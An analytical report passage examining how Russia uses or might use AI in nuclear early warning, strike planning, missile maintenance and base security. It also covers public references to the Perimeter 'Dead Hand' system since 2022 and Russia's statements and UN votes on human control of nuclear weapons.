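where *g* is the acceleration of gravity. A missile seen at 300 kilometres and moving at 3 kilometres a second has a value of about 760 kilometres. One at the same height moving at 7 kilometres a second has a value of about 2,800. A single pair of measurements can thus separate a short-range missile from an intercontinental one, and a neural network can learn finer distinctions from whole tracks.

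This method identifies the missile but not its warhead. If a missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead of similar weight, both versions will fly almost the same path. Such software would therefore not solve the General Staff officers' problem of unknown payloads. The article is evidence that engineers in a close ally are working on the method, but not that Russia's warning centre uses it.

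Training data are also a problem, because nobody has recorded a large nuclear missile attack. A network has to learn from test flights, space launches and simulations instead. It may do very well on all of them and still fail on something its designers did not think to simulate. The software behind the false alarm of 1983 failed in much the same way.

Yury Anoshko, who works on the warning system as director general of the company Radio Technical and Information Systems, accepts AI for calculations and for diagnosing faults in warning stations. Knowt reports that he wants people to make any decision based on warning data, because a software error could have irreversible consequences. He cited the film *Terminator* as a cautionary example.

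Sergey Suchkov, head of the Main Centre for Missile Attack Warning, described a real case from March 2022, when his equipment automatically detected a North Korean missile launch. Personnel then analysed the missile's parameters and made "the final decision on the validity of the launch", as Shakirov quotes him. This is good evidence of normal practice but weaker evidence about an emergency, since the officers were checking a launch by a country that often tests missiles. Under the probable rule described in the 2001 chapter, the alarm for a big enough attack could bypass this check.

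### Advising commanders and planning strikes

Stefanovich foresees machine learning being used after a warning to help decide how to move forces out of the way of an attack and how to plan the retaliation. Planning matters because nobody can know in advance which missiles will survive. If a plan assigns 400 warheads to 400 targets and only 60 warheads are left, someone has to choose which 60 targets to strike, allowing for the range of each surviving missile. Ordinary optimization software can do this very quickly once it has a list of priorities. AI would be more useful in the preceding step, which Stefanovich also describes, of examining images to identify targets, locate them precisely and find their vulnerable parts.

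The most recent Russian article on that step, *Analysis of reconnaissance information about enemy objects using artificial intelligence technologies* (Kuklin, 2025), concerns battlefield fire in conventional war. Kuklin, writing from the Mikhailovskaya artillery academy, discusses finding important, highly mobile enemy objects quickly enough to fire on them. Although the article is not about nuclear forces, the same techniques might help find an enemy's mobile missiles.

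CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* describes how Russian military authors imagine AI in a future command network. An "intelligent" component would forecast the depth and speed of an advance and the likely losses, then use these forecasts to draw up alternative plans for the commander to choose from. Such forecasts apply to a land battle and would be of little use to a staff planning nuclear retaliation.

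Some proposals put AI inside the weapon. Stefanovich thinks a hypersonic glider such as Avangard is so hard to guide externally in flight that it needs intelligent guidance on board. Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-armed underwater drone, would also have to navigate by itself for long periods. This autonomy affects what a weapon does after someone launches it, although with Poseidon it also raises the question of whether anyone could recall it.

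### Moving, maintaining and guarding the missiles

Authors from the missile forces' Peter the Great academy proposed an automated system in 2015 for supplying mobile missile units, including in wartime. Knowt gives their estimates of its effect:

- The management cycle becomes 1.9 times shorter.
- Information processing becomes 2.8 times faster.
- Decisions take 1.3 times less time.
- The likelihood of getting an order through under nuclear attack or electronic warfare doubles.

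These results come from a mathematical model, not from trials with troops, but they indicate what the authors expected. If the cycle consists only of processing information and making decisions, the first three figures are consistent when processing originally took about 59 percent of the time. About four-fifths of the saving would then come from faster processing, and the officers would decide only slightly faster than before. CSIS reports a similar imbalance in Russian commanders' work today, with over 55 percent of planning time spent drafting, presenting and approving documents.

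A probability can double only if it starts at 50 percent or less, so the last estimate implies that under such conditions an order about supplies was at least as likely to fail as to arrive. The estimate does not cover launch orders, which have better channels.

In 2018 three other researchers presented a neural network that predicts the remaining working life of missile system components. Their method first identifies which measurements best indicate wear and gives each a weight. They tested it in a full-scale experiment, but on civilian air-conditioning equipment. Stefanovich thinks such tools could be very useful because Russia has repeatedly extended the service lives of its old missiles. However, missiles differ greatly from air conditioners, and a wrong forecast could leave a faulty missile on duty.

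Mobile launchers depend on being hard to find. Russian authors fear that drones with AI could hunt nuclear forces or their command posts, and that low-flying American cruise missiles could use AI to regroup in flight and attack as a swarm. A 2021 classification by Matvienko and Uvarov divides possible uses of AI in the missile forces into eight groups and includes protecting launchers along their patrol routes with drones and robots.

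Russia has gone furthest in automating base security. Sergei Karakaev, the missile forces' commander, has said that automated systems such as the Typhoon-M vehicle use radar and optical sensors to detect saboteurs. The missile division at Kozelsk has remote-controlled guns. According to Knowt, the Dym-2 system protects launch sites for Yars and Avangard missiles with thermal cameras and salvo fire, and can work autonomously or under human control. Defences for the new Sarmat missile will use neural networks to recognize people and objects.

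If that description of Dym-2 is right, a guard gun is the machine nearest to Russia's nuclear weapons that can use lethal force on its own. Its most likely victim would be a Russian soldier whom the software failed to recognize, so researchers are working on how such systems can tell friend from foe.

### Keeping communications alive

Matvienko and Uvarov list the management of communication networks first, ahead of information security. The task is to find the best path for messages through a network whose condition keeps changing. After an attack destroys some relay stations, software can reroute messages through those that remain much faster than a person could, without affecting what the messages contain.

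The missile forces had been working on the same problem with simpler means. Karakaev, then a lieutenant general, announced a fourth generation of automated control systems, each with triple-redundant links, according to DefenceTalk's *Strategic Missile Forces Upgrade Command and Control Systems*. If each of three independent links had a 30 percent chance of surviving, at least one would survive about 66 percent of the time. Links that run through the same building or use the same frequencies are not independent, so the real benefit would be smaller. Software that reroutes traffic around damage can make better use of the links that survive.

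### How many of the proposals concern a launch

The table sets out the seven technical works discussed above. The last column gives their most direct plausible connection with a decision to launch.

| Work | Task | Connection with a launch decision |
|---|---|---|
| Peter the Great academy authors, 2015 | Supplying mobile missile units | None |
| Neural network for wear, 2018 | Maintenance | None |
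| Matvienko and Uvarov, 2021 | Eight groups of tasks | One group, decision support in combat |
| Zhuravlev, by 2023 | Processing radar imagery | Could shape a warning |
| Bogdanov, Petrov and colleagues, 2022 | Counting jet aircraft | Could shape a warning |
| Kuklin, 2025 | Finding battlefield targets | None |
| Apochkina, Prokofyeva and Aporovich, 2025 (Belarus) | Recognizing missile types | Could shape a warning |

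None of the seven proposes letting AI decide whether to launch. Three could affect what leaders hear about an attack, and one includes advising commanders among its many tasks.

Stefanovich, a civilian researcher, comes closest to discussing automatic launch. He considers fully automated retaliation technologically feasible but writes that a person always remains part of the decision. He thinks giving launch authority to machines "may well return to the agenda" if strategic stability deteriorates quickly, but he does not recommend it.

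The military scholar Igor Fazletdinov insists that AI, however advanced, should not exclude people from the control of nuclear weapons, and Knowt describes this as a strong consensus among Russian military scholars. Karakaev calls the system for delivering combat orders automated but not automatic, and denies that progress in AI will lead the strategic forces to give up human duty shifts.

Karakaev's remark must be reconciled with Viktor Khalin's statement that Russia can retaliate in both automated and automatic mode. Karakaev may have been describing how crews deliver orders every day, while Khalin may have been describing what the equipment could do in a war. Karakaev's promise about duty shifts would also remain true if the crew on shift only watched the machinery, so it is better evidence that crews will be present than that they will have authority.

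### Enthusiasts and sceptics

Many authors in the general military journals have high hopes for AI. Some whom Puranen and Kukkola cite expect it to make weapons five to fifteen times more effective, and others believe it can make wartime decisions from incomplete information as the situation changes. The predicted gain in effectiveness means little for nuclear missiles, whose value depends mainly on whether they survive and receive an order. The claim about incomplete information matters more, because a president facing an unconfirmed alarm would have to decide under those conditions. It also has the weakest evidence, since there is no record of correct decisions about nuclear attacks for a program to learn from.

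The journals also treat AI as a danger to Russia's own deterrent. Puranen and Kukkola report that some writers think AI could make decapitating or disarming strikes feasible by finding and hitting targets more effectively. In 2023, Protasov and other Defence Ministry researchers described two possible outcomes. AI might produce a "universal" deterrence in which strategic stability is absolute, or it might wrongly convince one side that it had superiority, making accidental escalation more likely.

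Writers who express doubts about military AI are often the same ones who support it. Buravlev and Vetoshkin (2024), in *Искусственный интеллект*, conclude that AI cannot replace the human intellect, which has moral and spiritual sides as well as the ability to acquire knowledge. Yet Puranen and Kukkola also cite their article for the view that falling behind in military AI would threaten Russia's security. In *Problems of using artificial intelligence systems in military affairs* (2021), Burenok, who is enthusiastic about the technology, described eight problems of complying with the laws of war. Both positions give reasons for keeping a person responsible for the use of AI, and an author can hold either without opposing AI in the forces.

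Stefanovich's objections are the most relevant to nuclear command. An enemy who cannot break into the launch network might still feed false data into the systems that supply it, and he thinks the growing use of software makes such interference more serious. He also fears that officers will come to rely entirely on the software. This would increase the danger, because an officer with no independent view of the situation could not detect the deception. To address opacity, Shakirov proposes borrowing methods of auditing AI from fields where safety testing is more mature, though few of those fields have to keep their systems secret from outsiders.

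Poor data are a problem even without enemy interference. CSIS finds that Russian developers of command software often begin work without complete or timely information about what users need, partly because the ministry still collects it on paper questionnaires. Responsibility for the data is split among organizations that duplicate one another's work. The missile forces may be better organized than the rest of the military, but they rely on some of the same institutes and companies.

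Dependence on foreign technology is a more complicated worry. The Defence Ministry adopted a domestic operating system, Astra Linux, for its command systems in 2013, and Russian developers are adapting software to domestic processors such as Elbrus. CSIS reports that developers also adapt foreign models whose trained weights anyone can download, including the French Mistral, the Chinese Qwen and the American LLaMA. A ministry can run such a model on its own computers, where no foreign supplier could switch it off. But it would still know little about the data used to train the model, which is a reason for caution, especially in nuclear command.

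### What the surveys found and what has changed

Western surveys of this literature agree with Shakirov on the main point. *The Role of AI in Russia's Confrontation with the West* (Bendett, 2024) found that Russian military authors expect machines to eventually replace people in military operations but insist on keeping people in control for now. Much of the reassurance in the journals concerns the current state of the technology, so an author who opposes automatic decisions because programs make mistakes might accept them if programs improved. Fazletdinov's objection would still hold, because it applies to any level of AI.

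In remarks quoted by Fox News, Bendett also inferred from Perimeter's continued existence that Russia prefers semiautomatic systems to fully automated ones. Khalin later said the equipment can operate in both modes, which weakens that inference.

CNA's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (2022) includes translations of several journal articles written after the invasion of Ukraine, among them a forecast of future wars and an article on defence against drones. The literature continued in this direction, and by 2024 Burenok was writing about artillery, armour and drones in *О перспективах развития вооружения, военной и специальной техники*, an article on the lessons of the war. CSIS finds that the armed forces have also shifted effort from a single, all-encompassing command network to software for particular battlefield tasks, especially managing drones. Surveys that relied on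 the ambitious plans of 2018 to 2021 are therefore out of date about where Russia is concentrating its effort, at least in the conventional forces.

*Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), starts from the premise that AI is rapidly entering nuclear and related weapon systems. In Russia's case, the open literature supports that premise for guard robots and some processing of sensor data, but offers no comparable support for launch orders.

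The newest Russian writing still treats the adoption of AI as an unsolved problem. Much of *Key issues in the implementation of AI technologies for national military security* (Zatsarinny and Ivanov, 2025) is about American policy, the obstacles to using AI and the training of specialists. Alexander Zatsarinny covered the same subjects in a talk at the Interior Ministry's management academy in June 2026. Comparisons with the United States are a standard way to argue for more money, so they do not show that Russia is about to copy any particular American system.

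Software that handles text is probably changing fastest. CSIS reports that Russian specialists put military image and sensor analysis at readiness levels 6 to 9 on a nine-point scale, where 9 means proven in use, but text analysis only at 1 to 3. CSIS expected developers to close this gap by adapting commercial language models, which have since improved greatly. In a nuclear headquarters, such a model might begin by summarizing reports and drafting documents, which would not count as launch authority. But the commander would read the model's summary, and if he had only minutes, he might read nothing else.

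## Public threats that invoke the Dead Hand since 2022

In a televised order on 27 February 2022, three days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, Putin told Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu and General Gerasimov to introduce "a special combat duty regime" in the deterrence forces (translation from TASS, *Putin orders "special service regime" in Russia’s deterrence force*). He blamed aggressive statements by NATO officials. The order did not mention Perimeter, but it may have involved the command network that Perimeter depends on.

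### What the order of February 2022 changed

Foreign governments did not know what the phrase meant. In The War Zone's *Strategic Ukrainian Port Of Mariupol Now Surrounded By Russian Forces*, a senior American defence official called the order escalatory but said Washington was still trying to assess what it meant "in tangible terms". Podvig thought the order might be the first of its kind since the Soviet Union collapsed. DW's *Putin puts nuclear 'deterrence' forces on alert* (2022) also reported doubts about the order's effect.

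Russia normally keeps its land-based and submarine missiles ready for combat at all times, and only its bombers are not on alert, according to The Washington Times (2022), citing the Associated Press. The new regime, which *Putin Orders Russian Nuclear Weapons on Higher Alert* (Bugos, 2022) describes as a heightened alert status, could therefore have done little to make most of the arsenal readier to fire.

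Podvig suggested that the order concerned the command system instead. He described it as an action that "makes the command and control able to react if necessary", and told the newspaper Kommersant much the same, according to *Putin puts Russian nuclear forces into special combat service mode*. His description sounds a lot like the preliminary command. If Putin sent that command, he did so when Russia was not under nuclear attack, and he met one of the three conditions for a reserve post to launch without him.

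On 28 February, Shoigu reported that duty shifts with extra staff had started work at the command posts of the missile forces, the Northern and Pacific fleets and the long-range bombers (Mazurenko, 2022, *Nuclear weapons*, quoting the Russian news agency RIA). By this more modest official account, the order added people to the command system but did not automate any of it.

Russian experts disagreed too. *Special Mode Of Combat Duty* (2022), from the Moscow research organization PIR Center, quotes the center's consultant Vasily Lata, who saw the order as another signal. It also reports exercises on 1 March in which submarine crews practised manoeuvring in winter storms and missile units near Irkutsk hid their Yars launchers in forests. Forces train for both tasks in ordinary years, so the exercises do little to show which explanation is right.

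Shoigu's account is probably true, because it names specific command posts and a specific change, but it may be incomplete. Podvig's account could also be true, since a leadership that had just enabled its command network would want full shifts at every post and have good reason to announce only the shifts.

### Medvedev, Trump and two submarines

Dmitry Medvedev's reference to the Dead Hand in 2025 came out of a quarrel over President Trump's deadline for Russia to agree to a ceasefire in Ukraine. Trump first set the deadline at 50 days, then shortened it to about ten. Medvedev wrote on X that each new ultimatum was "a threat and a step towards war" with Trump's own country, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Trump deploys two nuclear submarines as Putin tight-lipped* (2025).

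On 31 July Trump called Medvedev a "failed former President of Russia" who thought he was still in office, and told him to watch his words. Medvedev answered on Telegram the same day (Euromaidan Press, *Trump again confirms US nuclear submarines near Russia after Medvedev threats*). He wrote that if a few words from him could provoke "such a jittery reaction", Russia must be completely in the right (Axios, *Trump orders nuclear submarines closer to Russia "just in case"*, 2025). He advised Trump to remember his favourite zombie films and then brought up the "fabled 'Dead Hand'" (bne IntelliNews, *Trump orders nuclear submarine deployment amid escalating dispute with Russia's Medvedev*).

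The next day Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines "to be positioned in the appropriate regions" in case Medvedev's "foolish and inflammatory statements are more than just that" (Weissert, 2025, *Trump orders US nuclear subs repositioned over statements from ex-Russian leader Medvedev*, Associated Press). Smith, Volskyi and Lukovenko (2025), in *Trump Deploys Nuclear Submarines in Row With Russia* for Agence France-Presse, called this an extraordinary escalation of an online war of words. *Trump moves nuclear submarines after Russia’s Medvedev makes threats*, a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, gives the same facts.

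Trump's announcement was as vague as Medvedev's hint. He did not specify whether the submarines carried nuclear weapons or only ran on nuclear power, bne IntelliNews notes, and the Navy and the Pentagon declined to comment. The difference matters because American missile submarines can already hit Russia from far out at sea, so moving one closer would mainly shorten its missiles' flight time to Moscow, which Russian officials already complain is too short.

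On 4 August the Kremlin played down the submarines and urged restraint in nuclear rhetoric, according to *Russia warns against 'nuclear rhetoric' amid Trump row* (Shelton, 2025). It did not respond with a military step of its own or address Medvedev's reference to the Dead Hand.

### The bunker story in state media

When journalists reported the rebuilding of Object 1335 in September 2026, the Kremlin stayed silent, but the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta told readers that Perimeter was doing its job, since nobody even thinks of a nuclear attack on Russia. This argument is weak because nobody launched a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union before Perimeter existed, and Russia's submarines would deter an attack without it.

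On 28 September the military commentator Mikhail Khodarenok, a retired colonel, told the state news site Vesti that Russia's likely adversary keeps devising strikes that would paralyse the leadership and so escape retaliation. He said this "will never happen" because, if contact with the leadership fails after a series of nuclear strikes on Russia, Perimeter "will set our strategic nuclear forces in motion" and inflict unacceptable damage.

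Khodarenok mentioned two of the conditions from the insiders' accounts, lost contact and nuclear explosions. He left out the prior authorization and the officers in the reserve post, so a listener would conclude that the machine acts alone. Six and a half hours earlier, the same site had published an article in which the political commentator Alexander Kazakov described Perimeter as a system for guaranteed *delivery* of an order to retaliate. The editors do not seem to have noticed or minded the difference.

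Other outlets presented automation as a virtue. On 1 October Life.ru, the state-funded tabloid site, relayed an interview with Stanislav Krapivnik, a former US Army officer, under a headline beginning "The living can be bribed". A second headline said Perimeter could not be frightened or deceived.

About five hours later, the Defence Ministry's television channel, Zvezda, reported a speech at the Valdai Club in which Putin made nearly the opposite point. He recalled the false alarm of 1983 and said any algorithm would have treated it as clear grounds for a strike, whereas an experienced officer doubted the signal and was right. Vesti also reported his remark that people have intuition and can find unconventional solutions. Putin was talking about launching on a warning, while Perimeter is meant to act only after explosions, so one could share his distrust of algorithms in the first case and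 still want an automatic system in the second.

*Parlamentskaya Gazeta*, the Russian parliament's newspaper, promised in mid-October to explain the "growing panic" in the West. Its article relies on Blair's 1993 story, Yarynich's interviews and Karakaev's 2011 confirmation. It attributes one interview to a magazine called "Weird", presumably *Wired*. That interview adds a waiting period to the usual sequence. If the sensors detect nuclear explosions but the General Staff is still in contact, Perimeter waits, probably for between 15 minutes and an hour, and shuts down if there are no further signs of attack. If contact is lost, launch authority passes to whoever is on duty in the bunker. The Russian state newspaper took this account, in which a person makes the launch decision, from the foreign press.

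The last of these articles, *Insurance against apocalypse*, appeared in the Belarusian state newspaper SB News on 4 December 2026. It dismisses the Sunday Times report as propaganda meant to justify anti-Russian hysteria, but affirms that Perimeter exists and calls such systems one of the last barriers against a third world war. It attributes the claim that artificial intelligence helps run Perimeter to The Sunday Times, and mocks that claim as a horror story about Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. Rossiyskaya Gazeta had printed the same claim as fact ten weeks earlier. Although the Russian and Belarusian governments are close allies, their newspapers evidently had no agreed line on what the system is.

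### Authority and knowledge

The speakers differ greatly in how far their words commit Russia. The table ranks them by political authority.

| Speaker | Role in a launch | Likely knowledge of Perimeter | What he said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putin, president | Makes the decision | Can ask for any detail | Ordered the special regime in 2022 without naming Perimeter; praised a doubting officer in 2026 |
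| Medvedev, deputy chairman of the Security Council | None known | Some from his presidency of 2008–2012, perhaps out of date | Recalled the "fabled" Dead Hand |
| Karakaev, missile forces commander when he spoke | Headed forces that would carry out the order | Detailed | Perimeter is on combat duty; order delivery is automated but not automatic |
| Khodarenok, television commentator | None | Unknown | Perimeter will set the nuclear forces in motion |

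Karakaev, the commander, knows far more about the equipment than Medvedev does, so his dry confirmation in 2011 is better evidence about it than anything Medvedev has posted. Medvedev's post still had a much larger effect on world politics.

Life.ru reported that on 5 December 2026 Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov told journalists to listen to serving officials and not to former ones, after media reports cited a former Kremlin official on alleged plans to use nuclear weapons. By that standard, Medvedev's statements count because the former president still holds office, but Khodarenok's do not.

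### Why publicity and vagueness both help

A retaliation system deters only an enemy who knows about it, so Belyakov's proposal included an official notice to the adversary. Russia has since confirmed that Perimeter exists but has not explained how it works.

Suppose an attacker expects to kill Russia's leaders and thinks officers in a reserve post would retaliate 60 percent of the time, because some might hesitate. A fully automatic system would, in the attacker's view, retaliate 95 percent of the time. If the attacker is sure that people decide, the expected chance of retaliation is 60 percent. If a few hints convince the attacker that there is a 40 percent chance the system is automatic, the figure becomes

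0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 95 = 74 percent.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the hints raised the expected chance of retaliation by 14 percentage points without any change to the system itself. Real hints can also raise that expectation, even if the speaker says nothing false, as when Khodarenok left out the officers.

Britain also combines publicity with secrecy. According to SB News, each new prime minister handwrites letters to the commanders of Britain's four missile submarines, telling them what to do if a nuclear war has begun and they have lost contact with headquarters. The public knows that the letters exist but not what they say, and the government destroys them when a new leader's letters arrive. An enemy might hope that a letter forbids retaliation, and talk of an automatic Dead Hand is meant to remove that kind of hope.

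Russia also has an ordinary military reason to be vague about how Perimeter works. If it published a list of the system's sensors and communication links, an attacker would know what to destroy or imitate. Its secrecy is therefore not evidence that it is bluffing.

Hinting at the Dead Hand also has drawbacks for Russia. An adversary who believes that a machine might launch by mistake has reason to fear Russia's system even when Russia's leaders want peace, and in a crisis might treat a routine test as preparation for war. Repeated hints also lose their effect, because listeners learn that mentioning the Dead Hand requires nothing of the speaker and start to discount it.

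### Signalling or performance

Two foreign analyses treat Medvedev's threats as part of Russian policy. In *US nuclear signalling towards Russia*, a comment for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, Lavikainen (2025) calls Medvedev's July 2025 post a nuclear threat against the United States and considers Trump's surprisingly strong reply useful for deterring Russian coercion. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, September 15, 2025* (2025) treats Medvedev's later warning, that a no-fly zone over Ukraine would mean war between NATO and Russia, as an escalation of the Kremlin's own rhetoric.

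They have some good evidence. Medvedev posted that warning on both his Russian and his English channels, so he was addressing foreigners. He also kept making nuclear arguments long after the quarrel with Trump, including in his law journal article of November 2026, and he has kept his post. The Russian government could have stopped his threats if it had found them harmful.

The post itself looks more like a personal performance than a planned nuclear signal. Medvedev was answering an insult within hours, and he included a joke about zombies. The threat also did not fit the dispute, because Perimeter would matter only after a nuclear attack on Russia, while Trump was demanding a ceasefire and talking about tariffs. Moscow would probably not have followed a planned signal with an appeal for restraint four days later.

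The most likely explanation is that Medvedev writes much of this himself and the Kremlin tolerates it because he can frighten foreign audiences and entertain domestic ones while the president's spokesman remains free to sound reasonable. Washington cannot safely ignore him, and Trump's reply shows that even a taunt can lead an American president to announce a movement of nuclear forces. The order of February 2022, by contrast, was at least deliberate signalling. Putin gave it formally to the two men who would have to carry it out, and Shoigu reported back the next day.

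### Threats as evidence about the system

A threat is informative only if the speaker would be less likely to make it if it were untrue. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that Russia operates Perimeter in automatic mode. Suppose also that Russian commentators would boast about it 90 percent of the time if it is automatic and 60 percent of the time if it is not. Hearing the boast should then raise the observer's estimate only to about 27 percent. If commentators would boast equally often in both cases, the estimate should not change. This seems closer to the truth for people like Khodarenok, who want to discourage an attack and may not know which mode Russia uses. Hearing the boast from several outlets adds little, because they draw on the same few sources.

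Still, the threats are not necessarily exaggerated. Khodarenok's description may be accurate for the automatic mode that Khalin says the equipment has, but nothing in his interview indicates that he knows whether Russia uses that mode.

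## Russia's statements and votes on human control

Hints about an automatic Dead Hand are aimed at Russia's adversaries. Many other governments instead want Moscow to make a human-control pledge, a public commitment that people, not machines, will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Four other nuclear powers had made one by the end of 2024. Russia voted against a UN resolution on the subject in 2025, but within months it made a statement that closely resembles a pledge.

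### What the other nuclear powers promised

In a 2022 working paper, the United States, Britain and France jointly pledged to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, as quoted in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball 2026). Informing a decision includes telling a president that missiles are on the way. Software that did this without a human check would break the pledge, even if the president still made the decision himself. Executing the decision includes getting the order to the missiles.

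The US State Department used the same wording in the first draft of its 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of voluntary guidelines. The published version leaves it out, so endorsing the declaration does not commit a government to human control of nuclear weapons.

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a narrower statement on 16 November 2024, affirming the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". A president who ordered a launch because a computer wrongly reported an attack would still comply with this statement, because he would have made the decision himself.

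*Messages from Moscow* (2026), an analysis of Russia's diplomacy on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, identifies no comparable Russian statement from these years. In June 2024, someone at a Moscow conference asked Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov whether Russia could ensure its nuclear security in an era of AI competition. Reuters reported that he said it could, because its work on nuclear deterrence would keep it secure for decades. The question was about the strength of the arsenal, so his silence on who controls it means little.

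### Russia's position on military AI

Russia accepts human control of AI weapons in principle, but wants each state to decide what that means in practice. In a 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the Russian Federation called human control "an important constraint" and wrote that states could ensure it "by means other than direct control". It listed eight such means:

- making the system more reliable and tolerant of faults
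- limiting the types of target
- limiting how long, where and on what scale it operates
- intervening in time and switching it off
- testing it in realistic conditions
- letting only trained people operate it
- controlling its production
- controlling its disposal

Only timely intervention seems to require a person to act while the system is running, and even this is ambiguous because the submission allows intervention by a human operator "or the upper-level control system". That system could be a machine supervising another machine, or it could be a staffed headquarters, since Russian engineers count personnel as part of an automated system.

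Russia prefers that states discuss the subject in a group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons, which meets under a convention on conventional arms. The group decides by consensus, so Russia can block any outcome. Russia rejects the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in 2026. The submission calls them destructive and says they exclude major developers of AI weapons, including Russia.

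Russia's main argument against "responsible" use is that nobody has settled who judges whether a state's conduct is responsible, or by what criteria. This is a fair criticism of voluntary guidelines, but its alternative has the same weakness, since each state would judge its own conduct.

Russia has voted accordingly, opposing the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023, 2024 and 2025. In the 2024 committee vote, ten days before the Biden-Xi statement, it also voted against ten individual paragraphs, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024).

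### The 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command

Mexico began consultations in July 2025 on the first General Assembly resolution about AI in nuclear command. Austria, El Salvador, Kiribati, Malta and Kazakhstan, a Russian ally, joined it in sponsoring the October draft. The final text is the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence into command, control* (2025). It has four operative paragraphs:

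1. The Assembly demands that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology".
2. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that such systems, where they use AI, will stay under human control and "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also urges them to put these policies into practice and to inform other states voluntarily.
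3. It stresses the need for common understandings and confidence-building measures.
4. It places the subject on the provisional agenda for the Assembly's next session, in autumn 2026.

The first paragraph applies to systems with or without AI, so it would cover a launch trigger made of 1980s sensors and relays, like the one Viktor Surikov said he had designed for Perimeter. The second paragraph would not, because it applies only to systems that use AI.

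Russia explained its position on 30 October 2025, the day before the vote in the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), Russia's delegate argued that states should not separate this issue from wider strategic stability. The delegate said nuclear powers should be the main participants in any discussion because the subject is extremely sensitive. The delegate also called the resolution premature because states have not agreed on what artificial intelligence or human control means, and argued that without shared definitions, any commitment would be speculative and open to many interpretations.

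The point about human control has some merit. Switzerland voted for the resolution but complained afterwards that it neglects what is particular about ensuring human control over nuclear weapons, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). The objection to the missing definition of AI is weaker, because a state can comply with the first paragraph without deciding whether a given program counts as AI. The resolution also did not require Russia to reveal secrets, since its request that states share information is qualified by the phrase "without prejudice to national security".

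Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) gives the results.

| | First Committee (for, against, abstaining) | General Assembly, 1 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole resolution | 115, 8, 44 | 118, 9, 44 |
| Preamble paragraph on AI's technical flaws | 94, 8, 47 | 104, 7, 47 |
| Paragraph 4, on next year's agenda | 101, 7, 43 | 104, 8, 44 |

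The eight opponents in the committee were Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The Central African Republic joined them in the full Assembly.

Three of these opponents had promised human control in 2022, and the resolution's preamble notes the British and French promise and the American and Chinese statement. China abstained, and according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained. A vote against it is therefore poor evidence that a government wants machines to decide on the use of nuclear weapons.

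The record also lists no separate vote on the first paragraph, so no government has voted specifically against the demand for human control. Russia, the United States, Britain and France all asked for votes on the resolution or parts of it, but only the two passages in the table were put to separate votes.

Mexico had softened the text during the consultations. Egypt said it regretted that the text had become less ambitious and that the nuclear powers had rejected it anyway.

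Russia and the United States also voted against two broader resolutions on 1 December, one on military AI and one on autonomous weapons, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Britain and France opposed neither, so their objection seems to have been specific to nuclear weapons. The United States said the resolution on military AI risked leading to "a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology, according to Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025). Russia had different reasons, but both governments were resisting rules that other states would help to write.

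### The national report of 2026

Russia made its own statement in a report to the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under the treaty, in force since 1970, five states have recognized nuclear arsenals and the other members agree not to acquire any. Members meet every few years to review the treaty, and in 2010 they asked all members to submit national reports.

The report notes that, under the Military Doctrine and the deterrence policy, the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. It states that Russia ensures "decisive human involvement and judgment". This applies "in the field of nuclear weapons" and "on an ongoing basis", and the highest military and political leadership exercises "strict control". It says this approach "remains an absolute constant" despite technological progress, in the translation quoted by *Messages from Moscow*.

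Kimball quotes an English version that has "strict oversight" instead of "strict control". The difference probably comes from the Russian word *kontrol*, which often means checking or supervision. If the original uses that word, the leaders' role may be weaker than "strict control" suggests.

The table compares this passage with the earlier pledges and with the American report to the same conference, which Kimball also quotes.

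| Statement | Who decides | What it covers | Is AI named? | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Not specified | All actions critical to informing and executing the decision | Not in the pledge itself | No, but it is a promise about future conduct |
| United States and China, 2024 | Not specified | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes, in a further remark on military AI | No, it affirms a need |
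| Russia, 2026 | The president | "The field of nuclear weapons" | No, only "technological progress" | No, it describes existing practice |
| United States, 2026 | The president | Informing and executing decisions to start or end nuclear use | Not in the sentence quoted | No, but it is a promise about future conduct |

None of these statements is a treaty commitment, but both governments have firmer domestic policies. In 2024 the US Congress made it national policy that AI must not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out the president's decisions. Russia's deterrence policy binds its officials, though the president can change it by decree.

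**"Involvement and judgment".** "Involvement" is weaker than "control", since an officer who confirms every alarm the computer raises is involved but controls very little. The word "decisive" makes up for much of this weakness because it implies that the outcome depends on what people do. "Judgment" is stronger than anything in the other three statements. It suggests that somebody has to weigh the evidence, which an officer with orders to turn a key whenever a light comes on does not do.

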